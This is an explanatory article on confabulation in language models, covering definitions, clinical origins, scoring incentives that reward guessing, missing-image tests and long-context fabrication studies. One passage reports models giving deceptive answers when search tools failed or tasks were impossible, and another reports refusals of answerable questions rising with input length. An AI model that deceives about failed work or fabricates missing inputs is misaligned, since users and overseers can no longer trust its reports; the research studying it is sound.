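# Confabulation in language models: how fluent text hides gaps and contradictions, and how to check it

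## What confabulation is and what the word is used for

Confabulation in a language model is fluent, specific content presented as fact but unsupported by the text the model was given or anything it learned in training. The standard example is a citation to an article that does not exist. Hallucination is a broader term that covers any false or unsupported output, whatever its cause. Researchers took both words from psychiatry and still disagree about where to draw the line between them. This matters in practice because a method that catches confabulations in one sense can miss most of them in another.

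### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text it can read when it produces the next token: the instructions, the question, any supplied documents and whatever it has written so far. The context window is the maximum length of the context. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. When tokens are drawn at random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

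So a model's output becomes part of its input. If the second sentence of an answer contains a wrong date, that date is in the context for the third sentence, alongside the user's documents. The same is true of a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer and that developers train reasoning models to write at length. The model generates these steps as tokens, like the rest of its text, and its answer builds on them.

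This procedure never labels a statement as supported or unsupported. A fact from the model's parametric knowledge (what training has stored in its weights) and a name that merely fits the sentence both come out as probable next tokens. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to 784 factual questions. The test used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, and always took the most probable token. Correct answers averaged a probability of about 0.90 per token and incorrect ones about 0.86, with heavy overlap. The five most confident confabulations all had probabilities near 0.95. When asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscar ceremony, the model confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the correct answer.

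That result comes from one small model, which also graded the answers, though a second grader with web search agreed with it fairly well. The result covers only output probabilities, not whether a model's internal activations carry a better signal.

### When the input contradicts itself

Conflicting information can cause trouble, as missing information does. In an invented example, someone gives a model two memos about the same order and asks for a summary. One memo puts delivery on 3 March and the other on 17 March, and neither memo refers to the other.

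A useful summary states that the memos give different delivery dates and includes both. But a summary might give only 3 March and omit the second memo's date. It might put delivery on 10 March, a compromise that neither memo supports. Or it might read: "Delivery, originally planned for 3 March, has moved to 17 March after a postponement." Neither memo mentions a postponement, but this version is the smoothest and includes every date in the file, so a reader who had not seen the memos would have no reason to check them.

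Coherence repair is a descriptive label for the last three responses, in which the text continues smoothly past an inconsistency by choosing a side, blending the two or inventing a link, without any notice that this has happened. It only partly overlaps with confabulation. The postponement and the compromise date are confabulations, since nothing supports them. The silent choice of 3 March is not, because one memo gives that date, although the summary still misleads by omission. Checking each statement against the sources will therefore expose the invented postponement but can miss the silent choice.

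The closest definition in the literature, from *Confabulation* (2024), describes a narrative impulse to arrange the available information into self-consistent stories, even when there are too few details to do so. The paper treats this impulse partly as an asset because people also use stories to make sense of incomplete information. That seems fair for fiction or brainstorming, but it doesn't help the person waiting for the delivery.

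### Where the word comes from

The term "confabulation" originally described a behavior of patients with memory loss. Korsakoff was the first to describe it, according to the systematic review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*. In 1901 Bonhoeffer separated a spontaneous kind, with dream-like content, from a "confabulation of embarrassment", in which the patient covers a gap in memory, often with real memories moved to the wrong time. Kopelman later revised the terms to "provoked" and "spontaneous", which clinicians mostly use today. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes provoked confabulations as responses to direct questions and spontaneous ones as independent of any external stimulus. In both kinds, the patient has no intent to deceive and typically believes the story.

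Healthy people do something similar. In a 1977 study recounted in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), Nisbett and Wilson asked people why they preferred one item over another. People gave plausible reasons that did not match how they had made the choice. Some confabulations also represent reality accurately, and *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* challenges the standard definition of confabulation as "false memory" for that reason. Similarly, a language model that guesses a date correctly has made a true statement without any basis for it, and its next guess may be wrong.

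The main argument for using "confabulation" in computing is that "hallucination" is inaccurate. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that language models have no sensory experiences to mistake for reality. Instead, they said, models make up details without recognising them as wrong, which clinicians call confabulation. They conceded that the word is less well known and less evocative, and denied any wish to humanise the software. They also compared models to a brain whose left hemisphere runs unchecked, with human oversight serving as the missing right hemisphere, a comparison that goes well beyond what their argument about terminology requires.

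In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (June 2026), de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues at the University of Groningen's medical centre make a more careful version of the argument. They keep "hallucination" for speech recognition systems such as OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke. Those systems at least have a signal to misread. For text models they prefer "confabulation", and they list missing information, vague or ambiguous prompts, and tasks with several reasoning steps or a trick in the question as conditions that bring it on. Leading questions raise the risk in both people and models. If a model merely repeats an error from its training data, they consider it misinformed rather than confabulating.

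Their caveat, which matters more than the comparison, is that the likeness lies "primarily at the level of observable behaviour", in gap-filling and coherence-seeking, while the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. Human confabulation reflects a breakdown in how a conscious system tracks the source and order of its memories. A language model predicts the next token and has no episodic memory or executive control that could fail. Because this is a perspective article, they argue for the likeness but do not measure it. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) similarly caution that they intend their own comparisons with human memory only as explanatory analogies.

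Even the behavioural likeness is uncertain, because clinicians do not agree that confabulating patients are filling gaps. Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, examined 16 patients with amnesia. They counted patients as spontaneous confabulators if they had ever acted on a confabulation, and measured provoked confabulation by the number of intruding items in a verbal learning test. Each form occurred without the other, which suggests that they are separate disorders rather than degrees of one. The confabulating patients were also no more likely than the others to answer questions about things that do not exist, as would be expected if they had a simple urge to fill gaps. However, the group was small, and a later case supports the gap-filling account. Patient C, in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff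 Syndrome*, had a raised rate of confabulated answers to questions about his past to which the right reply was "don't know". Still, a language model that supplies a biography for a person who never existed may resemble the popular picture of a confabulating patient more than it resembles Schnider's patients.

### Two definitions that pull apart

After the word entered machine learning, researchers tried to define it in a measurable way, and they took opposite approaches.

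Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve the word "confabulation" for claims that are wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, even though the instructions are identical. They exclude answers that are consistently wrong because the training data contained a misconception, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, also describes confabulated answers as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent across repeated generations.

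Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve "confabulation" for errors that persist. (Yarin Gal of Oxford is a co-author of both papers.) They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, with several versions of the instructions and five settings for the random draws. If any attempt gives the right answer, the model evidently had access to the fact, and they label the error a "semantic illusion". If no attempt is right but at least one contains something like "I don't know", they label it expressed uncertainty and do not count it as hallucination. They call the error a confabulation only if every attempt is wrong and none expresses doubt.

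The term "semantic illusion" comes from an old puzzle in psychology. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. De Boer and colleagues use the same question to illustrate confabulation.

Under both definitions, a model is confabulating if it gives a different wrong answer each time and never the right one. The definitions differ when the answers are sometimes right, and when they are always wrong in the same way.

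| Answers on repeated asking | Confabulation as arbitrary error | Confabulation as persistent error | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Yes | No, a semantic illusion | Yes, for the unsupported wrong answers |
| A different wrong answer each time | Yes | Yes, if none admits doubt | Yes |
| The same wrong answer each time, learned from bad data | No | Yes, if none admits doubt | No, but still a hallucination |

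Each definition suits a different kind of detector. If confabulations are arbitrary, the natural test is to sample several answers and measure how much their meanings differ, as semantic entropy does. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with systematic errors. If confabulations are persistent, comparing answers is less useful because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so detection relies more on the model's internal states and outside sources of fact.

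Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations against their own labels, on trivia and other factual questions, with two fairly small models (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Among the methods that rely on uncertainty, those that read internal states were best at detecting persistent errors, and those that look for verbal signs of doubt were worst. The gap between error types was larger for correction than for detection. When uncertainty-based detectors flagged an error, the model reached a right answer for about 30% of semantic illusions and about 4% of confabulations. Methods that bring in external knowledge did better on the persistent errors, but corrected only about a fifth of them.

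The size of the persistent category depends heavily on the experimenters' instructions, however. When the instructions only requested an answer, 36% of the wrong answers counted as confabulations. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share fell to 4%, and nearly all the difference moved into expressed uncertainty. Models' tendency to guess without such an instruction has to do with the incentives in training and testing. The uncertainty-based detectors missed about half of the remaining confabulations, which is worrying, but few remained and the miss rate varied widely between methods. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that testing more paraphrases could also turn up right answers and shrink the category further.

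The test needs few queries, since about ten paraphrases were enough to give stable labels, but it also requires an answer key. Without one, someone with a doubtful text can ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers vary, but cannot tell whether any of them is right.

Researchers have not settled on either narrow sense. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder use the word for invented facts about entities unknown to the model. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) use it for fluent but incorrect content in general. "Hallucination" is also used inconsistently. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with that word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four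 said their own work had done so.

The broad definition from the opening seems the most useful for judging a text in hand. It defines confabulation as fluent, specific content stated as fact without support in the context or in what the model has learned. Readers can often check for support, and they don't need to resample the model to see how its answer varies, which they often can't do. But they can't inspect what the model has learned, so in individual cases it can be impossible to tell a confabulation from a falsehood the model picked up in training. A detection score obtained under one of the narrow definitions does not measure performance under the broad one.

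### What an accuracy score leaves out

A benchmark that reports only the share of right answers does not distinguish a refusal from a confident invention. *The Character of Confabulation*, a study from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tries to separate them with Kopelman's typology. It uses three measurements as proxies for features of his patients' behaviour. The entropy of the token probabilities (how widely the model's probability spreads over possible next tokens) represents confident delivery. An elaboration ratio represents the amount of story around the answer, and the gap between the model's reported and actual confidence represents failed self-monitoring. Together, the measurements sort responses into six categories. This sorting agreed substantially with human labels on 50 examples (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

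The test covered 200 responses from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, with its written reasoning switched on or off. With reasoning off, the model refused to answer 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question, got 17% right, and confabulated on 66%. The study classes these confabulations as spontaneous (29% of questions) or provoked (37%).

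Reasoning improved the model's accuracy, even among the questions it did not refuse, where the share of right answers rose from roughly one in ten to about one in six. But a user would also have seen far more false statements. Without reasoning, no more than 28% of the responses could have been wrong answers, because the rest were refusals or correct. With reasoning, two thirds were confabulations, which are worse than refusals because after a refusal the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

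The study uses "spontaneous" for a confident, elaborate style of answer. In the clinic, a spontaneous confabulation is one that nobody asked for. Every response in the study answered a direct trivia question, so by the clinical standard all of the confabulations were provoked.

Switching reasoning off also does not make small models cautious in general. Kazei also ran Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning on a different set of questions, and it answered 51% of them wrong and refused 19%. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the model's training data ends, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. On the 296 questions about earlier matters, it got 156 wrong and never refused.

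## Testing whether a model admits that something is missing

The most direct way to test whether a model admits gaps is to remove an image, a file or a fact that a question depends on, ask the question anyway and check whether the model points out that something is missing. Many models don't, including some with excellent scores on ordinary benchmarks. This seems to be partly because of how developers train and grade models, and partly because recognising a name weakens a model's tendency to refuse.

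### Why training on correct text still produces errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that confabulation begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. It would happen even if the documents contained no false statements. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If a particular birthday is missing from the documents, the model can't tell the right date from the other 364, but it has still learned that a date comes after words like "was born on".

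The proof compares writing statements with an easier task, recognising valid ones. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. A language model can sort the pile: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

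Here V is the number of valid statements, which is often much smaller than E. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. This gap should be small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could do better on its training objective just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

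If a model has never seen a person's birthday and can't answer "I don't know", it spreads its probability evenly and gives each date 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so when sorting, the model rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong about half of the pile. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate in writing of at least 363/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365.

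For facts that follow no pattern, the lower bound on the error rate is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning is based on an estimator of Alan Turing's. When many items in a sample appear only once, many others have probably not appeared at all. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong because every capital appears in the data many times.

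A finished product can still avoid errors by abstaining. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes a false statement. It is badly calibrated by the formula's definition, but users wouldn't mind. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception, because models can abstain.

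The theory also depends on what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up theory paper, points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no semantic notion of truth. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 argument avoids this by dividing plausible statements into valid and erroneous ones. But it assumes that all the training text is valid, which is never the case, and Kalai and colleagues expect the mistakes in real data to push error rates above their bound.

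### Why grading rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to remove false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that some false statements remain because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

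The remedy is to penalize wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses L points and the model is right with probability p, a guess earns p − (1 − p) × L on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Setting L to t/(1 − t) means that guessing scores better than abstaining only when p is above the threshold t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 preprint incorrectly gives 2). A guess that is 60% likely to be right then earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. Under plain accuracy grading, the same guess earns +0.6.

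| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Average score of a guess that is 60% likely to be right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | Any | +0.6 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 | Guess |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

A model's accuracy doesn't show how often it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results without web access on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on most of the rest. A leaderboard that counts only right answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead. If each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, o4-mini averages −0.51 per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.04.

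Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The paper's main proposal is the "open rubric", in which the question includes the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess when errors are harmless and abstain otherwise. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple safeguard, they also had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers conflicted.

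Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would leave it out. When the rubric was stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

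This is good evidence about which choices each scoring rule favours, but weaker evidence that scoring is why models guess, because the experiment prompted already trained models and did not train any under the new rules. The incentives still make that explanation seem plausible to me, since developers select models on these scores.

### A default refusal that familiarity switches off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside a model when it guesses, which incentives don't explain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was offering to customers at the time. They traced how features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, strengthen or suppress one another as the model produces an answer.

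In their account, a question activates "can't answer" features by default, and these lead the model to say that it doesn't know. When the question names a well-known person or thing, "known entity" features suppress this refusal and allow the model to answer.

A model can recognise a name without having learned the fact in question. If the name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal, the model produces whatever answer seems most plausible. Anthropic's researchers suspect that many hallucinations arise this way.

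Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different invented title, with dates ranging from 2002 to 2007, although he finished it in 2001. A model may well have learned the name of a published computer scientist without storing the title of his thesis. That could explain the invented titles, but the researchers did not look inside the models.

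Evidence from a second model suggests that the familiarity signal does affect behaviour. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes how Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. By artificially strengthening these features, they could make the model refuse questions about familiar people or invent details about unfamiliar ones. They found the features in the version that had only been pretrained, but the same features also influenced refusals in the chat version, so later training had apparently put an existing signal to a new use.

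*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* also describes a case in Arabic, where the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering still worked on this false belief, so the signal appears to track whether the model recognizes an entity, not whether its belief is true. All of these findings come from small, old models, and current ones may work differently.

### Deleting the image

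Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford ran the removal test on models that accept images (*Mirage*, 2026). They wrote 200 questions that make no sense without a picture, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them with no picture attached. The questions covered 20 categories, from medical scans to licence plates. Nothing in the prompt hinted that an image was missing. They used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and counted every response that did neither as a "mirage".

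All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described nonexistent images more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, read out a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations because in a mirage the model invents the entire input, not just a detail. Mirages are still confabulations in the broad sense.

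The rate of mirages depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction improves accuracy when there is an image, but here it seems to have led the models to assume there was one. A line stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rate sharply. Models pointed out missing images more often in ordinary chat apps than through developer interfaces, until the researchers added that line.

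The medical results are the most worrying. The group asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with prompts that falsely said an image was attached. "Normal" was among the common answers, but the model diagnosed some disease more often, including heart attacks and melanomas that would need urgent treatment. If an upload failed but the software still reported an attachment, a patient could receive a diagnosis based on no image.

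### Why a right answer doesn't pass the test

Asadi and colleagues found that checking whether a model's answers are right doesn't show whether it is using an image. They gave four leading models the questions from six image and video benchmarks with the visuals removed, and the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy.

That figure isn't adjusted for lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that normally scores 80% would be expected to score 50% by guessing at random, which is 62.5% of its normal accuracy. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted entirely of such questions. But lucky guesses can't explain the group's most striking result.

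Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out test questions, it beat every leading image model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned to exploit patterns in how the questions were written, and the comparison favoured it because it had trained on questions from the same source. Since a model can score this well without seeing the X-rays, a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that any model can read them.

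Telling a model that something is missing also changes its behaviour. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when it was told that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess than when the prompt didn't mention the removal. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as if an image exists. They acknowledge that they did not identify the mechanism, and the extra instruction might have lowered accuracy in other ways. Whatever the mechanism, a test should keep the original wording and check whether the model admits that the image is missing, regardless of whether its answer is right.

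To repair the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% that random guessing among five options would give. The filter probably keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute.

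### What training on missing inputs changes

OpenAI had run a similar test a few months earlier. It removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and counted how often models answered anyway. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

The system card explains much of the improvement. OpenAI had trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it. Some tasks were questions about an image that had been removed, and others involved search tools that returned errors. When tested with such broken search tools, the model gave deceptive responses 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. On coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, the rate fell from 47% for o3 to 17%.

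So models can learn to report a missing input when developers reward them for it. It is less clear how well this generalizes. The system card also reports results on AbstentionBench, which contains questions that are underspecified, rest on false premises or have no answer. GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3, a much smaller gain than on the missing charts.

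GPT-5's mirage rate in the Stanford study was also far higher than 9%. The numbers don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different questions, graders and settings, and the Stanford group included versions with reasoning turned down or off. But the gap does mean that a good result on one deletion test is weak evidence of a good result on another. Newer models aren't reliably better either. Asadi and colleagues, who also tested GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, found that the latest version of a model sometimes had a higher mirage rate than its predecessors.

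### Abstention in 2026, and its price

Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge, differ widely between developers. The website Live in the Future reports rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, three models from earlier in 2026.

These numbers are second-hand, and the 86% is easy to misread. GPT-5.5 also got 57% of the questions right, so 86% can't be the share of all questions it got wrong. It appears to be the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, with abstentions making up the rest. On that reading, GPT-5.5 usually guessed when it didn't know the answer, and it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions.

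A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by refusing every question, so the rate means little on its own. The safeguard in the *Nature* experiment lowered accuracy because it sometimes discarded a right answer that the model's other attempt had contradicted. Similarly, the small DeepSeek model that refused most trivia questions with its reasoning switched off could have answered some of them correctly. AbstentionBench recall, the measure in OpenAI's system card, also doesn't penalize needless refusals, because it counts only the questions on which a model should abstain.

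In a fair removal test, the tester therefore asks each question twice, in separate conversations, once with the material and once without. Suppose a tester has 50 questions about 50 charts. One model invents answers for 5 of the missing charts and refuses 2 of the questions whose charts are present. Another invents nothing but refuses 30 of the questions whose charts are present. The first model's fabrication rate is 10% and the second's is zero, but the first would be more useful to most people who need to read charts. For someone reading scans for tumours, five invented findings in fifty might be too many. The same method works for long documents if the tester includes both questions that can be answered from the text and questions that can't.

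## Finding the length at which answers stop being grounded

As the input grows, models tend to miss relevant passages and mix up similar ones, and many become more likely to invent answers that the documents don't contain. A model's answers may stop being grounded in the documents well before the input reaches the maximum context length that developers advertise. Users can look for this point by asking the same mix of questions, some answerable from the documents and some not, at several input lengths.

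Suppose a property manager gives a model 300 leases and asks what rent a tenant named Hartwell pays. The model might reply that no such tenant exists, although her lease is in the middle of the file. It might give the rent of a tenant named Hartwood. Or, if there is no Hartwell, it might give a rent typical of the building. Only the typical rent is clearly an invention. If Hartwell exists and the model gets her rent wrong, the manager can't easily tell whether it misread a lease or made up a number. The cleanest way to test for invention is therefore to ask about people and things that don't exist.

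### How trap questions work

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) used trap questions like this to test 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Software generates the test documents by filling templates with invented facts from a database. An earlier paper, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), gives leases as an example. The database lists each lease's parties, dates, amounts and clauses, including which clauses are absent, and the templates vary the style and the order of sections. No language model writes any of the documents, and the database is also the answer key.

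Some questions ask for a fact from one document, and others require the model to count or add up facts from many. The trap questions ask about entities that appear nowhere in the documents, or about optional details that a document leaves out. If a model gives a specific answer about an entity that doesn't exist, it must have invented the answer. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that get a specific answer.

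Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. The rates below come from the temperature at which each model fabricated least, so they somewhat understate how often the models fabricate.

### Fabrication at three lengths

At 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 English words, GLM 4.5 did best, fabricating answers to 1.19% of the trap questions. Only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%. Roig writes that 17 models exceeded 25%, but the paper's table shows 20, and its median of 25.8% means 17 can't be right. Roig discloses that generative AI drafted most of the text and built the tables, with human review.

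Twenty-six models were tested at 128,000 tokens, and five stayed below 10%. At 200,000 tokens, only 11 models remained and none stayed below 10%. The best was Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B, at 10.25%.

These totals exaggerate the effect of length because the set of models changed too. GLM 4.5 doesn't support 200,000 tokens, so it wasn't tested at that length. Of the seven models with rates below 10% at the shortest length, only two were also tested at the longest. A fairer comparison uses only the 11 models tested at all three lengths.

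| Lowest fabrication rate | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 4B 2507 | 25.30% | 29.79% | 26.02% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Median of all 11 models | 23.31% | 22.08% | 41.04% |

All 11 models fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, but the median fabrication rate barely changed between 32,000 and 128,000. GLM 4.6 scored well at 32,000 tokens but invented answers to most of the trap questions at 200,000, so a good score at one length doesn't guarantee a good score at another.

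Fabrication didn't always rise with length. Seven of the 26 models fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Roig mentions three of them, all poor performers overall, but GLM 4.7 was also among the seven, and its overall accuracy fell by only about three points. Some of the other decreases are probably noise, since they were only a point or two and one model had fabrication rates of 21.6% and 24.0% on two servers with the same hardware.

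The study has other limits. Roig is its only author and works for Kamiwaza AI, a company that sells AI software to businesses. The documents are in English and come from templates, so they are tidier than real files. Roig says a system that can't extract facts from them will also fail on real files, but that success on them doesn't guarantee success on real ones. The study includes no closed models, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

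### A test with no fabrication at all

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, got a very different result in tests that included closed models. Eliav asked five models for details missing from a software-generated reference book about 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, and no model invented an answer in 5,760 responses. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash received up to 512,000 tokens of the book, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open-weight Qwen models received up to 128,000.

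Eliav's traps were probably easier because they asked for missing details about things that had an entry in the book. A model that found the entry could see that the detail wasn't there. Many of Roig's traps asked about things with no entry. The small Qwen models also fabricated nothing, so the difference between the two studies can't simply be that closed models are better.

Eliav also counted any refusal as correct, and refusals became more common as the book got longer. When a question contained a wrong figure and asked the model to confirm it, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to answer 15% of the time at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 512,000. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 90% at 128,000. Eliav acknowledges that some models may therefore have passed the traps by refusing whenever they were unsure. But Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered ordinary questions at 128,000 tokens,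 getting more than 80% of them right in three of the four text formats that Eliav tried.

The paper has a single author and hasn't been peer reviewed, but it is reasonable evidence that some current models rarely invent details missing from a tidy reference text. It also shows that long inputs can make a model less useful without making it fabricate.

### Finding facts and refusing to invent them

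A model that is good at finding facts can still fabricate answers when there are none to find. In Roig's test at 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B extracted facts from single documents almost equally well, with best scores of 91.5% and 90.2%. But GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3.4% of the trap questions, and Llama 3.1 70B to 49.5%. The two models would score about the same on a benchmark that only includes answerable questions.

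Telling a model not to make things up can reduce fabrication, but sometimes it also makes the model miss facts that are in the text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted made-up facts into text from Balzac's novels and tested four models with and without such an instruction. For GPT-5-mini at its limit of 272,000 tokens, the instruction raised the score for avoiding fabrication from 73% to 90% but lowered the share of stated facts it found from 89% to 72%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the instruction barely changed either score. GPT-5-mini also graded all the answers, including its own, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

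A tester therefore needs to try the exact instruction they plan to use, because its effect varies between models.

### Temperature

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and people often recommend this setting for factual work. Roig compared it with temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. In 48 of them, one of the higher temperatures gave the lowest fabrication rate. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models.

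I think that conclusion is too strong. A temperature of zero was compared with three other settings, so if temperature made no difference, zero should have had the lowest rate about a quarter of the time. It had the lowest rate in 42 of the 90 comparisons, or nearly half. If anything, this slightly favours zero. But the differences were often small, and the choice of model mattered far more.

A better reason to avoid a temperature of zero with long inputs is that some models got stuck repeating themselves until they hit the output limit. With Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens, this happened in 14% of responses at a temperature of zero and 2% at 1.0. With GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the rates were 2.6% and 0.05%. Repetition is easier to notice than an invented rent, but the user still doesn't get an answer.

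### Whether the middle still gets lost

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) prompted much of the early concern about long inputs. It tested models on questions accompanied by 10, 20 or 30 short passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Models did best when it was near the beginning or the end. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20% when the passage was in the middle, and at its lowest was below the 56.1% the model scored with no passages. Each passage had at most 100 tokens, so even 20 of them made a very short input by today's standards.

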